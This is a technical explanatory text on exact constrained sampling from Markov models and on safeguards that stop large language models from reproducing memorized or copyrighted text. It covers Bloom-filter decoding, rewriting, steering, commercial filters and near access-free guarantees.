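A constraint solver removes choices that lead to dead ends, such as the final B in RADADACAB when the output needs two more letters. It keeps any choice that leaves at least one way to finish, even if the model is very unlikely to finish that way. If the generator then picks among the remaining symbols with the model's usual probabilities, it produces some permitted sequences too often and others too rarely.

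Pachet, Roy and Barbieri (2011), in *Finite-Length Markov Processes with Constraints*, trace the difficulty to the model's limited memory. A constraint can link symbols that are far apart, but in a Markov model each symbol depends on only the last few. Programs that search for a sequence satisfying the constraint may find one, but they give no guarantee about its probability.

### The target distribution

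A correct sampler follows the model's own distribution, conditioned on the rule. If P(x) is the probability that the unconstrained model writes the sequence x, the target is

P(x | rule) = P(x) / Z if x obeys the rule, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of P(x) over all permitted sequences. Z is therefore the probability that the unconstrained model would obey the rule by chance. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and leaves their proportions alone, so a permitted sequence that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely.

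A program can sample from this distribution by generating whole sequences freely and discarding those that break the rule. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is practical when Z is one in ten but not when it is one in a billion. Belief propagation samples from the same distribution without discarding any sequences.

### Working backward from the end

Belief propagation is a general method for calculating probabilities in a network of linked variables. It is exact when the links form a chain, as they do between the successive states of a Markov model. For every state s and every number r of symbols still to write, it calculates g(s, r), the probability that the unconstrained model would finish from there without breaking the rule. The calculation begins at the end of the sequence, where g is 1 if the rule allows the sequence to stop in that state and 0 if not. It then works backward:

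g(s, r) = Σ P(y | s) × g(s′, r − 1),

where the sum runs over the symbols y that the rule permits next, and s′ is the state that y leads to. Once it has these values, the generator writes the sequence forward, choosing each y with probability

P(y | s) × g(s′, r − 1) / g(s, r).

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole sequence cancels every g except the first, which is Z, and the last, which is 1. The generator therefore produces x with probability P(x)/Z, as required.

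Suppose that the ABRACADABRA generator, with order 1 and L = 4, has written RADADACA. The model gives B probability 1/2 and C and D 1/4 each, but D would complete the forbidden fragment ACAD. If the output needs two more letters, B and C are both certain to lead to a permitted ending (BR or CA), so their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If it needs three more, B leads to a dead end, so its g is 0. C must be followed by A, and the last letter can then be B or C but not D, so the g of C is 3/4. The generator must therefore choose C, although B is twice as likely under the model.

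### Feasible but unlikely continuations

Pachet gives an example in which neither choice is a dead end. The corpus consists of short sequences of integers, some of them repeated many times:

| Sequence | Copies in the corpus |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 5 | 1,000 |
| 6, 3, 4 | 1,000 |

A variable-order model with contexts of up to two symbols generates two more symbols after 0, 1, and the second must be 4. The rule here is a required ending, but the calculation would be the same for a ban on copying.

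After 0, 1, the corpus continues with 2 ten times and with 3 eleven times. Both can lead to a 4, so a generator that checks only feasibility keeps their probabilities at 10/21 and 11/21. But 4 always follows 1, 2, and it follows 1, 3 only one time in eleven. The probability of writing 2 and then 4 is therefore 10/21, and the probability of writing 3 and then 4 is 11/21 × 1/11 = 1/21. Dividing each by their sum gives the correct probabilities for the first symbol, 10/11 for 2 and 1/11 for 3, so the generator that checks only feasibility chooses 3 nearly six times as often as it should.

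A calculation that takes less compute might estimate the chance of a 4 from the last symbol alone. In the whole corpus, 4 follows 2 in 10 of 1,010 cases and follows 3 in 1,001 of 1,011. Most of those cases come from the sequences that begin with 6, which have nothing to do with a sequence that begins with 0, 1, but the estimate still makes 3 look like a much better choice than 2.

| How the generator weighs the first symbol | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
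| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks only that a 4 is still possible | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| Estimates the chance of a 4 from one-symbol contexts | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Calculates it from the model's own contexts | 0.909 | 0.091 |

All three methods always end on 4, so checking the output for broken rules would not reveal the error. The approximate look-ahead also does worse than no look-ahead, because it looks ahead using a different model. A version of the Continuator from the European MIROR project used a feasibility check of this kind to let users fix notes at chosen positions. It met the constraints in real time but did not sample melodies with the correct probabilities.

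### Pairing contexts with automaton states

The backward pass is exact only if each state contains everything that affects what can come next. This includes the context, which determines the model's probabilities, and the automaton's state, which records how much of a forbidden fragment the end of the output matches.

In *Exact Sampling for Regular and Markov Constraints With Belief Propagation*, Papadopoulos, Pachet and colleagues (2015) built such pairs for order-1 models, where the context is the last symbol. A step from one pair to another has its usual Markov probability if the automaton allows it, and probability 0 otherwise. They tested the method on *Eugene Onegin*, generating eight-word sequences at order 1 with L = 4. For comparison, they walked through the automaton at random, choosing each step with the model's ordinary probabilities and discarding sequences that ended too early.

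The two methods together produced more than 20 million sequences. The random walk generated many sequences too often or too rarely, even when their true probabilities were similar, while the frequencies from belief propagation closely matched the true probabilities. Belief propagation was slower, producing about 3,500 sequences per second compared with about 5,500 for the random walk, but a conventional constraint solver produced only about 50. The backward pass has to run only once for a given model, rule and length, and the generator can then draw any number of sequences.

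A variable-order model needs longer contexts, as the integer example shows. One way to provide them is to treat every possible sequence of K symbols as a state. With the 25 pitches of Bach's Prelude in C and K = 6, that makes 25⁶ states, or about 244 million, before adding the automaton.

Pachet's construction keeps only the contexts that occur in the corpus and the shorter contexts to which the model may back off. After each new symbol, the model moves to the longest stored context that matches the end of the output, and the automaton reads the same symbol. The program creates a pair of context and automaton state only when some sequence can reach it.

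Pachet checked the construction on two corpora small enough to list every permitted sequence and calculate its probability directly. One was the integer example, and in the other the output could not contain 2 twice in a row. Belief propagation gave the same value of Z and the same probabilities as the direct calculation, apart from rounding. In 20,000 samples from the integer example, the generator chose 2 first 91.08 percent of the time, and the correct probability was 90.91 percent.

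### The Bach Prelude under a strict ban

The method is also fast on a real piece. Pachet's 32-note melodies based on the Prelude had to end on C and could not copy five notes in a row. At a maximum order of 6, the program needed 1,205 pairs of contexts and automaton states, compared with 244 million states in the dense version. The backward pass took less than a tenth of a second, and each melody took less than half a millisecond. None of the 600 melodies broke either rule.

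The number of pairs is small partly because the ban makes most contexts useless. With L = 5, no context longer than three notes can supply the next note, however many such contexts the model has stored.

Pachet also calculated Z for a model that always uses its longest known context. The last column follows from those values.

| Maximum order | Probability of obeying both rules by chance | Average attempts needed without belief propagation |
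| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.007 | about 144 |
| 2 | 0.0000000032 | about 310 million |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | no number is enough |

Spread evenly over 32 notes, the loss is equivalent to excluding about 14 percent of the model's probability at every note at order 1, and about 46 percent at order 2. These figures include the requirement to end on C, so the ban alone would exclude somewhat less. Belief propagation can still sample correctly at order 2, where trial and error would be impractical. At order 3 and above, no sequences satisfy the constraints.

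The 600 melodies therefore came from the generator that can switch to a shorter context. It runs a separate backward pass for each order up to the maximum and, at each note, uses the highest order from which it can still complete the melody within the constraints. It never got stuck, though even with a maximum order of 6 it relied almost entirely on two-note contexts. Pachet doesn't describe this as exact sampling from the original six-note model. The generator samples each note exactly for the order it has selected, but that order, and therefore the model, may change from one note to the next.

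A strict ban thus makes the generator rely on less specific statistics. A user who asks for six notes of context gets melodies based mostly on what Bach wrote after pairs of notes. The same happened in a longer melody of 64 notes with L = 6, where every eighth note had to follow the scale from C up to the next C. After the opening, the generator chose every note from a two-note context. Pachet suggests that fixing fewer notes would let the generator use longer contexts more often.

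### Replacing the ban with a penalty

A penalty always leaves something to sample, because every sequence the model could write remains possible. The graded penalty in *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* uses the same backward pass, so sampling is still exact, but from the model's distribution reweighted by exp(βR). With β = −1, if one sequence's score R is three points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about twenty. A ban is the limiting case in which listed material has a weight of 0.

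A positive β turns the penalty into a reward. To compare the two, the paper used a four-note motif, E A B C, that occurs six times in the first movement of Bach's partita for solo flute. For each setting, the program generated three continuations of 128 notes. The motif appeared 0.7 times per continuation on average without any weighting, 3.3 times with the reward, and never with the penalty. The reward clearly had an effect, but the evidence for the penalty is weaker, because a motif this rare would be absent from all three continuations by chance about one time in seven. An operator with a list of protected fragments could use the reward to make a generator quote them more often.

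The paper's larger experiments measured repetition within the generator's own output, not copying from the corpus. The program built its list of patterns from what it had already generated and updated it as it went. On five jazz solos, the penalty roughly halved the repetition of eight-note patterns, from 8.1 to 4.0 percent, as it had on Bach.

Less repetition doesn't imply less copying. In the Bach runs of 4,096 notes, the share of the corpus's four-note patterns that appeared somewhere in the output rose from 86.9 to 90.9 percent under the penalty. The generator stopped repeating the same few passages and used more of Bach's material. To test whether a penalty reduces copying, an experiment would have to take the penalty's list from the corpus and measure the longest sequences that the output shares with the corpus.

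### Control improvisation

Bans and penalties both start from the probabilities of a trained model. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, start from the properties that a set of outputs should have. Their original problem was to vary a jazz melody without either reproducing it exactly or making it unrecognizable. They ask for a random generator that meets three requirements:

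- every output obeys a hard rule;
- an output obeys a soft rule with probability at least 1 − ε;
- no single output has a probability above ρ.

A user can also set a minimum probability for each output, which is useful for testing software but usually unnecessary for music.

In their example, the generator produces variations on the string 001. The hard rule forbids two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft rule allows at most one change from the original, which only 000, 001 and 101 satisfy. If ρ, the maximum probability of any one string, is 1/4, those three can make up at most 3/4 of the outputs, so the generator must break the soft rule at least a quarter of the time. One solution gives each of the three a probability of 1/4 and each of the other two 1/8.

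Without a minimum probability, a solution exists exactly when at least 1/ρ strings obey the hard rule and at least (1 − ε)/ρ of them also obey the soft one. When both rules are expressed as deterministic automata, a program can count these strings and build the generator efficiently.

The example permits 001, an exact copy of the original. If the hard rule also forbids 001, four outputs remain, and only two of them are close to the original. With ρ still at 1/4, the generator now has to break the soft rule half the time instead of a quarter of the time. As in the Bach experiment, forbidding copies makes it harder to stay close to the source, but here the user can see the effect as a change in ε.

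The soft rule can also describe resemblance that extends beyond a single exact run. Fremont and his co-authors use an automaton that either follows a reference melody note by note or jumps to another point in it. A rule can require the number of jumps among the last k notes to stay between two limits, so that the output neither follows the melody too closely nor abandons it. However, the automaton has to track which of those notes involved a jump, so its size doubles each time k increases by one.

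The cap on probability doesn't prevent copying by itself. At ρ = 1/4, a quarter of the outputs could still be the original melody. The cap also applies only to complete outputs, so one copied phrase could appear in many different melodies, each below the limit. The generator that Fremont and his co-authors construct chooses evenly within each group of strings, regardless of the probability a trained model would assign them, so any resemblance to a style has to come from the rules.

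### Models without a finite set of states

The backward pass works for Markov models because a limited number of states summarizes everything in the past that affects what follows. In a large language model, each token can depend on all the text before it. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that calculating Z exactly is then intractable in general, even when the rule only fixes the number of tokens.

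The proof constructs a model that first generates m random bits, which assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. The text ends there if the assignment makes the formula true and continues for one more token otherwise. The probability that the text ends after m bits is therefore the number of assignments that satisfy the formula divided by 2ᵐ. A program that could calculate this probability could also count those assignments, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for every formula.

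The usual procedure for language models, setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, therefore does not condition exactly on the rule. It has the same flaw as the feasibility check in the integer example. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and the size of the error depends on the model and the rule. If nearly every continuation obeys the rule whichever allowed token comes next, zeroing the forbidden tokens gives almost the right distribution.

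Memorized passages are a less favorable case. Suppose a model is at the start of a 50-token passage, gives each token a probability of 0.99, and does not return to the passage once it leaves. The rule forbids copying all 50 tokens. A generator that only sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero copies the first 49 tokens about 61 percent of the time and then has to change the last one. Under exact conditioning, the model would usually leave the passage earlier and would copy the first 49 tokens only about 1.5 percent of the time. Both methods obey the rule, but the token-by-token check produces the longest permitted copy about forty times as often.

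## Blocking copied text in large language models

Papadopoulos and colleagues built their automaton for a single poem. Large language models train on hundreds of gigabytes of text, and exact conditioning is generally intractable for them, so their safeguards are less precise. Some safeguards check each new token against a compressed list of text fragments. Others edit the finished answer, give the model instructions, or change its internal calculations.

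### Checking each token

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced MemFree decoding in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it form a 10-gram on a list drawn from the training data. If they do, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. This is the maximum-order constraint with L = 10, applied one token at a time without looking ahead.

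Checking every 10-gram during generation avoids two problems with a simpler filter that waits for the whole answer and discards it if it matches the training data. When a model gives a memorized passage a very high probability, each new attempt tends to produce the same passage, and the user may never get an answer. A filter that looks only for complete matches would also accept an answer that copies several lines and then departs from the original.

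MemFree needs a lookup for every token, and the public corpus used in the experiments, the Pile, contains about 800 GB of text. Ippolito and colleagues therefore stored the 10-grams in a Bloom filter, which can test whether an entry is on a list without keeping the entry itself.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all 0 at first. To add an entry, the program runs several fixed calculations on it. Each calculation gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an entry, it repeats the calculations and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is still 0, the entry was never added.

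For example, ABRA and ACAD, two of the forbidden fragments from ABRACADABRA, can be added to a filter with ten bits, numbered 0 to 9. Each letter's number is its place in the alphabet, so A is 1 and R is 18. The first calculation adds the four numbers and keeps the last digit. The second multiplies the first letter's number by 1, the second letter's by 2 and so on, then adds the results and keeps the last digit. ABRA sets bits 2 and 3, and ACAD sets bits 9 and 6.

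| Fragment looked up | On the list? | Bits checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABRA | Yes | 2 and 3 | Blocked |
| ACAD | Yes | 9 and 6 | Blocked |
| RADA | No | 4 and 6 | Allowed, because bit 4 is still 0 |
| BRAB | No | 3 and 9 | Blocked by mistake |

BRAB does not occur in ABRACADABRA, but the filter wrongly reports a match because BRAB maps to bits 3 and 9, which ABRA and ACAD have already set. The filter cannot miss a listed fragment, because adding a fragment sets all of its bits and nothing resets them.

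A longer row of bits makes false alarms rarer. For N entries and a false-alarm rate of p, the filter needs −N ln p / (ln 2)² bits. At a rate of 1 percent, that is about 9.6 bits per entry, however long the entries are.

Ippolito and colleagues accepted that rate and included only 10-grams that occurred ten or more times in the Pile, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 GB, enough for about 1.3 billion 10-grams. A filter with every 10-gram in the Pile would have needed 40.5 GB. Lookups were fast. One processor core performed 10,000 of them in 50 milliseconds, and a 50-token output needed 42 on average.

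The smaller filter protects some authors less than others. If a novel appears in the corpus only once or twice, most of its sentences will not be in the filter, even if the model has memorized them.

### What MemFree let through

GPT-Neo, a model with six billion weights, reproduced more than 12,000 passages from the Pile word for word without the filter and four with it. Each of those four occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus.

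However, some of the filtered outputs were still recognizable copies. The model would change a word, a space or the spelling of a name and then continue the passage. If every word were one token, a model that had memorized the lighthouse sentence could write: "The lighthouse keeper set the clock back an hour each night so that her brother's ship would never be overdue." MemFree would have forced only two changes, at the tenth and twentieth words. The result shares 18 of its 20 words with the original, but no run of ten. In the experiment, most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter.

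Exact matching therefore undercounts memorization. To estimate by how much, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 based on the runs of one to four words they share. They treated any output scoring above 0.75 as memorized. By this measure, unfiltered models had memorized up to twice as many passages as exact matching found. The threshold is approximate. Ippolito and colleagues warn that readers might not regard every output above it as a copy, and they found some copies below it.

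### Rewriting copied passages

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, check the finished answer instead. Their method, BloomScrub, uses a Bloom filter of 25-character fragments to find text copied from a list of works, and joins overlapping fragments into longer quotations. It ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters, so it still finds a copy with an extra space, which MemFree can miss.

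If a quotation is too long, BloomScrub gives the answer and the quotations to be removed to a second language model, which rewrites the answer. BloomScrub then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If a long quotation remains after a fixed number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer. Because rewriting may fail, the system can guarantee the length limit only by refusing in these cases.

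Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further) on the articles so that it would memorize some. They then gave it the first 200 tokens of each article and had it write the next 200. Without a safeguard, the longest run of text it copied from the rest of an article was 542 characters. The longest run was 73 characters with MemFree, 54 with BloomScrub, and 41 when BloomScrub could refuse to answer.

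An answer can also copy from a different article, so the evaluation checked for matches across the whole collection. Around 20 percent of the unprotected answers contained a copied run of more than 100 characters, and BloomScrub removed nearly all of these runs. Runs of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9 percent of its answers. When the system was allowed to refuse, none of its answers contained runs of that length, so it must have refused at least 10.9 percent of the requests.

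The fine-tuning made this a demanding test. The results are useful for comparing safeguards, since every method was tested on the same model and articles. Because of the fine-tuning, though, they don't show how often a commercial model would copy the *Times*.

Giving the rewriting model the list of quotations reduced the share of answers that still had a copied run of more than 50 characters from 16.8 to 10.9 percent. The rewritten answers also differed more from the original articles than MemFree's did, because the rewriting model could recast whole sentences instead of replacing single tokens. One drawback is that BloomScrub can only check a complete answer, so the user can't read the text as the model writes it.

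### Instructions and steering

Operators can also simply tell the model not to copy. They usually do this in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *Reversed context-aware decoding*, or R-CAD, a program instead searches the protected works for a passage related to the user's request. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once normally and once with the protected passage in view. If these scores are s and s′, R-CAD uses

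(1 + α)s − αs′,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Tokens that the protected passage makes more likely lose probability.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with MemFree in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, using a benchmark called CoTaEval. They also tested adding random noise to the scores of the most likely tokens, and unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular works. They ran the tests on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on news articles.

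CoTaEval measures how closely a model's output resembles the original in eight ways, from the longest shared run of text to similarity of meaning. A method's win rate is the probability that it beats another randomly chosen method on a random measure and example. The benchmark also tests whether the model can still answer factual questions about the protected articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

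| Method | Win rate (%) | Score on factual questions (out of 100) | Speed relative to no safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning (best version) | 66.2 | 28.3 | 1.00 |

No method did best on every measure. Unlearning reduced resemblance the most but lost many of the facts. R-CAD kept its factual score only because it usually found no closely matching article and left the model's output unchanged. When it found the article that a question was about, the score fell to 5.7.

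MemFree cut the longest run in the *Times* test from 542 characters to 73, yet its win rate looks poor because most of CoTaEval's measures detect near-copies, which MemFree often fails to block.

System prompts did well in this comparison, but an instruction can make copying less common on average without improving the worst case. In the *Times* test, the longest copied run was 542 characters with or without a system prompt. On a second collection, of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the longest run was 575 characters with the system prompt, compared with 314 without it.

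The ranking also depends on the model. When Wei and colleagues put the protected news articles directly into the prompt, as a chatbot with web search might, the system prompt had a higher win rate than MemFree on Llama 2 7B (59.1 percent versus 45.7 percent) but a lower one on the larger Llama 2 70B (28.4 percent versus 62.8 percent).

### Changing the model's internal state

In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) tried to suppress protected material inside the model, before it affects the choice of a token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the model's internal state into a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept.

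SCOPE selects the top 1,000 features that respond more strongly to a set of protected texts than to general ones. During generation, it sets any of these features that rises above a threshold to zero, then converts the result back into the model's internal state. The method needs examples of protected text to find the features, but it doesn't look anything up while the model is writing.

On CoTaEval's news articles, SCOPE had an average win rate of 71.7 percent with the model Gemma 2 9B, compared with 64.5 for MemFree, 64.1 for R-CAD and 25.3 for a system prompt. The score on factual questions fell slightly, from 60.9 to 59.4. When Zhang, Hu and Wan amplified the chosen features instead of suppressing them, the model copied more, which suggests that the features contribute to copying.

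It's less clear that SCOPE's features represent protected text in particular. Some corresponded to dialogue or plot changes, which are just as common in novels whose copyright has expired. Zhang, Hu and Wan reply that the model did almost as well as before on articles outside the protected set, so the features can't simply represent the topic or format. But an average win rate doesn't limit how long a copied passage can be, and SCOPE gives no guarantee comparable to BloomScrub's.

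*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, found that suppressing copying inside a model can come close to blocking a whole subject. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five old novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, and measured what share of the following passage the model copied in long stretches. Without a safeguard, it copied 26.3 percent on average.

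One safeguard inspected the model's internal state before the model began to write, and refused the request if that state resembled those that preceded copying. This reduced the copied share to 2.9 percent. But the safeguard also refused 84 percent of questions about events in the novels. Without it, only 5 percent of the model's answers to these questions had resembled the book too closely. It also refused 16 percent of simple factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is in *Dracula*.

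Another safeguard is to train the model to prefer refusals over copied passages. This reduced the copied share to 0.2 percent, but 58 percent of the model's answers to factual questions became repetitive. With a different model, Mistral 7B, only 10 percent of answers were repetitive, no more than before the training, but the training also removed less of the copying.

The third safeguard subtracted the scores of a smaller model trained on the novels, so that tokens typical of those books became less likely. The copied share never fell below 19.2 percent. To keep the text fluent, the safeguard allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. When the most likely token has a probability above about 91 percent, no other token qualifies, so the model continues to copy the passages it has memorized best.

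*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reduces memorized output by filtering information inside an already trained model. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares the model with one that was not trained on the protected works.

### Filters in commercial products

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has had a filter for copied code since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the original version as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces.

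GitHub Copilot users can now choose to "Allow" or "Block" suggestions that match public code. With "Block" on, GitHub compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on its site. Most versions of Copilot then hide suggestions that match or nearly match.

The filter compares suggestions with an index of all public repositories, or project folders, on GitHub. GitHub updates the index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. The company reports that typically less than 1 percent of suggestions match public code. That figure doesn't measure how many copies the filter misses.

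"Block" also doesn't apply everywhere. Copilot's coding agent works in the background on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent leaves matching code in place even when the user has chosen "Block", and highlights it in a log with a link to the source. GitHub's table of policies marks two products that can only flag matches, so avoiding a copy in them depends on somebody reading the log.

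Microsoft offers filters that other companies can run on the output of their own models. The text filter flags known song lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web pages, and a separate filter flags code from GitHub. The code filter's index stops at April 6, 2023, so it can't detect code published after that date.

Google's Gemini models can stop in the middle of an answer and return the code RECITATION, which means that the text may infringe copyright. In a post on Google's developer forum, *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas reported that this happened when they tried to translate text from their own website. All the citations Gemini returned pointed to that site. A reply said that there was no way to turn the check off.

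Such filters don't stop every copy. Ippolito and colleagues obtained long memorized passages from Copilot in 2022 despite its safeguards, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the same result in tests of four commercial language models.

### Blocking text that people may use

All of these filters also block harmless text, which is called overblocking. Long names are one cause. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters, so an answer that mentions it can exceed a 50-character limit. BloomScrub's rewriting model often leaves such names alone because it can't rephrase them, but if refusal is on, the system rejects the whole answer. MemFree would make the model misspell or alter the name.

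Ippolito and colleagues estimated how much MemFree might interfere with ordinary tasks by looking for listed 10-grams in the reference answers of standard tests. In a test on summarizing scientific papers, 86.8 percent of the answers contained at least one match. Most of these matches were probably false alarms, since only 1.38 percent of all 10-grams matched and the filter's false-alarm rate was 1 percent. At that rate, a text with 200 different 10-grams has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

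Other matches were real but harmless. In summaries of US legislation, 3 percent of 10-grams matched, including names of laws such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. In a Russian test, 42.9 percent matched. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English and breaks many Russian words into several tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words.

These figures overstate the practical damage, since a match blocks only one token, not the whole answer. Ippolito and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by using longer n-grams, lowering the false-alarm rate, and exempting sources that the operator is willing to have copied, such as Wikipedia and legal documents.

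Programmers often write the same code independently. The common beginner's exercise "fizz buzz" is to print the numbers from 1 to 100, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". GitHub recommends it as a quick test of Copilot's matching feature because the usual solution appears in many public projects. When the feature is set to "Block", it could hide that solution even though programmers can write it without copying.

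A match may also be code that its author allows others to use. The MIT license, for example, permits reuse as long as the license notice stays with the code. If the user has chosen "Allow", Copilot shows where the matching code came from and which license applies, if it can find one. The user can then keep the code and follow the license. "Block" hides the suggestion whatever license the matching code has. GitHub explains that its promise to protect business customers against legal claims originally depended on this filter, and that it later extended the promise to customers who review the matches instead.

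Filters that match text cannot recognize a lawful quotation, because the string is the same whether a critic quotes two lines of a song in a review or a website prints them without permission. Some operators make exceptions for certain types of material. Microsoft, for instance, treats parts of recipes that have little or no copyright protection as acceptable.

### What each safeguard needs

An operator's choice of safeguard depends partly on what it can access.

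| Safeguard | Protected works | Access to the model | Extra computation | Guaranteed limit on copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | None | Ability to add instructions | Almost none | None |
| MemFree | A Bloom filter of their fragments | Token probabilities | One or more quick lookups per token | No listed 10-gram |
| R-CAD | A searchable copy of the full texts | Token probabilities | About twice as much | None |
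| BloomScrub | A Bloom filter of their fragments | Finished answers only | A new version of the answer in each round | No listed run above the limit, if refusal is allowed |
| SCOPE | Examples for finding the features | Internal states and a sparse autoencoder | Translation of the internal state at every token | None |

A company that runs its own model can use any of these methods, although it may have to train a sparse autoencoder first. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet often sees only the finished text, and so can use only the system prompt and BloomScrub.

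A Bloom filter also lets an operator check for copies without keeping the protected works on its servers, although someone needs the full text to build the filter. Adding a work is easy, but removing one, for example after a licensing deal, generally means rebuilding the filter, because entries can share bits and clearing those of one work could make the filter miss another.

The operator also has to know which works to list. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses Reddit posts for training. Some of those posts may contain text that users copied from elsewhere, and the company has no practical way to trace it all. It may discover a protected work only when the owner complains after training. It can then add the work to a filter, but the model may already have given copies to users.

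## Limiting the probability of copying with a reference model

A reference model can limit copying without a list of protected works. The developer trains the reference model without some or all of the protected works, then prevents the main model from making any output much more likely than the reference model would. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) formally defines this idea as near access-freeness.

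### The definition

Let C be a protected work and safe_C a model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x).

The number k is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the limit on the main model's probability of writing a given passage. Suppose the safe model would write a certain passage with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, or about once in a billion billion attempts. If k is 20, the main model can write it with probability at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about once in a trillion attempts.

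Because the limit holds for every output, it also holds for the total probability of any group of outputs. If the safe model has one chance in a billion of writing anything that readers would recognize as C, then with k = 20 the main model has at most about one chance in a thousand. The limit therefore covers near-copies, which n-gram blocking often misses, but someone still has to judge how likely the safe model is to produce one.

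The definition follows the two things a copyright holder usually has to prove: that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The safe model had no access to C, so any resemblance in its output is a coincidence, which copyright law permits. Vyas and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other, where both poems count as original.

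A user can still get a copy of C by pasting it into the prompt and asking the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so this doesn't violate the limit. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable because people don't blame a word processor for what users paste into it. The definition also applies only to outputs, so a model could meet it even if its weights contained the entire training set.

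### Two models trained on separate halves

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is a safe model for it. For each possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities. They then divide these values by their sum, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

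Suppose there are three possible outputs, and the first is a copy of a work in the first half:

| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller value | After dividing by Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The copy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Another text | 0.05 | 0.499 | 0.05 | 0.495 |
| A third text | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.495 |

Here Z is 0.101, and the probability of the copy falls from 0.90 to about 0.01. The budget is log₂(1/Z), or about 3.3 bits, so the combined model is about ten times as likely to copy as the second model alone. The more the two models agree, the closer Z is to 1 and the smaller the budget. If they had no outputs in common, Z would be 0 and the combined model could not produce anything.

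Another version multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, which leaves the copy in this example with a probability of about 0.09. This version limits the average of log₂(p/safe) over the model's outputs, called the KL divergence, instead of the largest value. Limiting the average can still allow rare but serious failures. With an average limit of 10 bits, a model could copy a passage in one output in a hundred even if the safe model would write that passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

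Vyas and colleagues also propose a rejection rule for a model trained on all the data. The rule discards any output whose probability under that model is more than 2ᵏ times the smaller of the two half-models' probabilities. They tested it on an image generator trained on the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10 and enough copies of two other images to make up about 2 percent of the training data. With k = 500, the rule discarded 3.5 percent of the generator's images, and none of the 2,000 images they sampled under the rule copied either of the two added images.

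With a budget of 500 bits, copying a particular picture of this kind would still be very unlikely, because they estimate that a safe model would produce it with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. But the same budget would not limit the probability of copying the passage with probability 2⁻⁶⁰.

### Works that are in both halves

The construction assumes that each protected work is in only one half. If both halves contain it, both models may memorize it. In the example, if each model gives the copy a probability of 0.90, the combined model does too.

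Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because reviews, blog posts and anthologies may quote the same passage. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related items, for example by author. If a work can occur in up to m items, they split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks it. A song quoted on a hundred web pages would then require 101 models, each trained on about 1 percent of the data. Repetition also encourages memorization, so the works most in need of protection are the most likely to break the assumption that each work occurs in only one item.

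### Spending the budget on every token

A language model has too many possible outputs to compare them all, so developers combine the two models' probabilities at each token, and every token uses some of the budget. At one bit per token, a 60-token passage uses 60 bits. If the safe model gives that passage a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the limit on the probability of copying it is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 1, which permits copying every time.

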